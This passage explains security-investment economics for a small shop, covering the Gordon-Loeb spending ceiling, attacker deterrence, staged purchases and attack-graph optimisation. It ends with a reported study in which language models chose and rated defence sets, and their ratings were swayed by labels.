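None of these steps sets a limit on total spending. The best-known rule for that comes from a model that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. If a breach would cost L, its probability is v without further spending, and spending z lowers the probability to S(z), then:

net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

The best amount to spend is the amount at which the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two families of curves S(z), this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

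The 37% is an upper limit on spending, which for the shop comes to about $73,600. V alone costs $47,000, well under the limit, but P and V together cost $84,500, which is over it. The pair may still be worth buying, because the limit comes from a model in which a company can spend any amount, and the shop has to buy P whole. If the shop could buy part of P, and each dollar removed the same share of the remaining loss, it would stop at a total of about $62,700, which is within the limit.

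The most exposed system should not always get the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, advises companies to value each set of data, estimate its vulnerability, and keep spending until the next million dollars would save less than a million. In its invented example, data worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach receives $4 million of protection. Equally valuable data with an 80% chance receives only $3 million, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk faster where vulnerability is high.

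The ceiling depends on the shape of the curve. Mathematicians later proved that it holds whenever each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that break this condition because enough money removes the threat almost completely. On some of them the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss, and with one technical requirement relaxed it approaches 100%. For example, if the only defence on sale costs $90,000 and removes the whole of a $100,000 expected loss, buying it saves $10,000 even though it costs 90% of that loss.

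A defender may also have reason to spend more when attackers respond to defences. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who sees how strong a defence is and then chooses how many attempts to make. Moderate spending can provoke more attempts, because the attacker has to try harder. Above a level of spending that Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence, no attempt is worth making. The defender may then do best by paying that price or by spending nothing, and a small change in the starting vulnerability can switch the best choice from one to the other. In some cases the best amount to spend approaches the full loss from a breach.

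In this model the attacker gives up when the chance of success per attempt falls below 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from success. A thief who spends $1 per email hoping to gain $2,000 would give up only if the chance fell below 0.05%, and V can't reduce it nearly that far. If the shop made each attempt cost $100, perhaps by requiring a real order first, the threshold would rise to 4.9%. In the breakdown used earlier, V and P together would leave a 4.8% chance, which is just below that threshold. Real thieves don't know their odds so exactly, but the calculation shows that raising the cost of an attempt may deter them for less money than adding another check.

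### Buying in stages

The shop could build V first, measure how well it works, and then decide whether to add P. If P removes 60% of the remaining loss, it is worth adding once that loss exceeds $62,500 a year. The shop expects to lose $60,000 a year with V in place, just below that threshold.

Delaying P costs almost nothing. Each month without it saves $3,125 and adds $3,000 in expected losses, though it also leaves the shop exposed to a large theft. When no other defence is in place, each month without V has a net cost of $7,750. A small team should therefore build the first defence quickly but can take its time over the second.

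In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a company gains by adjusting its security spending as attacks arrive. In their model, each attack makes another more likely for a while, and older protection gradually loses its effect. The net benefit of adjusting continuously was 2.6% to 15% higher than that of spending at the best constant rate, and the gain was largest for companies that started with little protection.

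Most of the value came from getting the average number of attacks right. For a company that started with no protection, a plan based on 27 attacks instead of the average of 61 gave up 7.6% to 11.4%. A plan that used the right average but ignored the clustering gave up at most 0.6%. These results come from simulated attacks and assume that spending can change at any moment, but the shop's spending can't. They still suggest that the shop needs a fresh count of attacks more than a sophisticated schedule.

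The shop needs a complete new estimate whenever it changes model. If a new model cut the attack success rate to 2%, the undefended loss would fall to $20,000, and V would not be worth keeping on expected savings alone. V costs $32,000 a year to run, so it breaks even only when the undefended loss is about $45,700. Newer models have sometimes been easier to attack than older ones, so the shop should rerun its attack tests before switching off any defence. Callegaro and colleagues find that the faster protection goes out of date, the less a company should invest in it. That favours defences that still work after a change of model, such as a check in code that an order belongs to the sender.

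### Optimisation over attack graphs

Organisations with many systems and dozens of possible defences can't compare every combination by hand, but they can draw an attack graph, in which each point is a stage an attacker can reach and each line is a step between stages. Each defence lowers the attacker's chance of completing certain steps. A program then searches for the set of defences within a budget that most reduces the chance of success on the attacker's best remaining route.

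Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of obtaining a refund from the shop and a 10% chance of obtaining another customer's address. A refund check that stops nine attempts in ten lowers the chance of a refund to 2% but leaves the chance of obtaining an address at 10%. A check that covers both routes but stops only seven attempts in ten lowers the chances to 6% and 3%. The weaker check is the better choice here, but a list of defences sorted by strength would rank it lower.

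A route's chance of success is the product of its steps' chances of success. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which standard software can handle quickly. Malacaria and Zhang (2026) report in *Structured but Fragile* that one such method usually solves graphs with 20,000 points in under four minutes. The answer is optimal only for the numbers in the graph, which are often guesses. Zhang and Malacaria (2023) argue in *Keep spending* that a solution that is optimal in such a model can still be improved on in the real world. The search also takes the budget as given, so it doesn't show whether the last defence was worth its cost.

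Malacaria and Zhang tested whether language models can make these choices. They gave versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven attack graphs with 6 to 30 points, drawn from known threats such as ransomware. The models chose nearly optimal defences on the four simpler graphs but fell clearly short of optimal on the larger ones. Part of the shortfall may be because the models were given each defence's strength only as high, medium or low, while the optimiser used numbers.

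The models were less reliable at rating other sets. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave a deliberately bad set an average of 1.76. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the same set "optimal defender", its average rose to 3.44. When the instructions called for numerical scores and did not mention risk reduction, the mislabelled set scored higher than the true optimum in 71% of cases. The models also rated Claude's sets lowest on average among the four models' sets, although by calculated risk Claude's were the closest to the optimum.

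Asking the models to write a program worked better. On 36 random graphs, every program that finished found the lowest possible risk, though Gemini's ran out of time on seven graphs and ChatGPT's on one. Newer models have since replaced these and may judge better. Still, asking a model which package is best is less safe for the shop than having it write a short script that lists all eight, then checking one row by hand. If the shop wants an opinion, it should first remove names and labels from the options.

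### How much analysis is worth doing

Analysis also costs money. On the shop's estimates, the choice between V alone and P with V is worth $1,500 a year. Spending two developer days to refine those estimates would cost $2,000, more than the first year's difference. Choosing V over nothing is worth $93,000, and the shop can make that decision using the package table and the break-even points, which take a morning to work out in a spreadsheet.

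A detailed attack graph is harder to justify, because it would take three weeks of a developer's time and cost $15,000, more than knowing exactly how well V works would be worth in a year. A bank with dozens of defences and possible losses in the millions could easily recover that cost, but the shop has only three defences and eight packages. The shop would do better to spend a few days attacking a prototype of V and keep the attacks for testing the next model.
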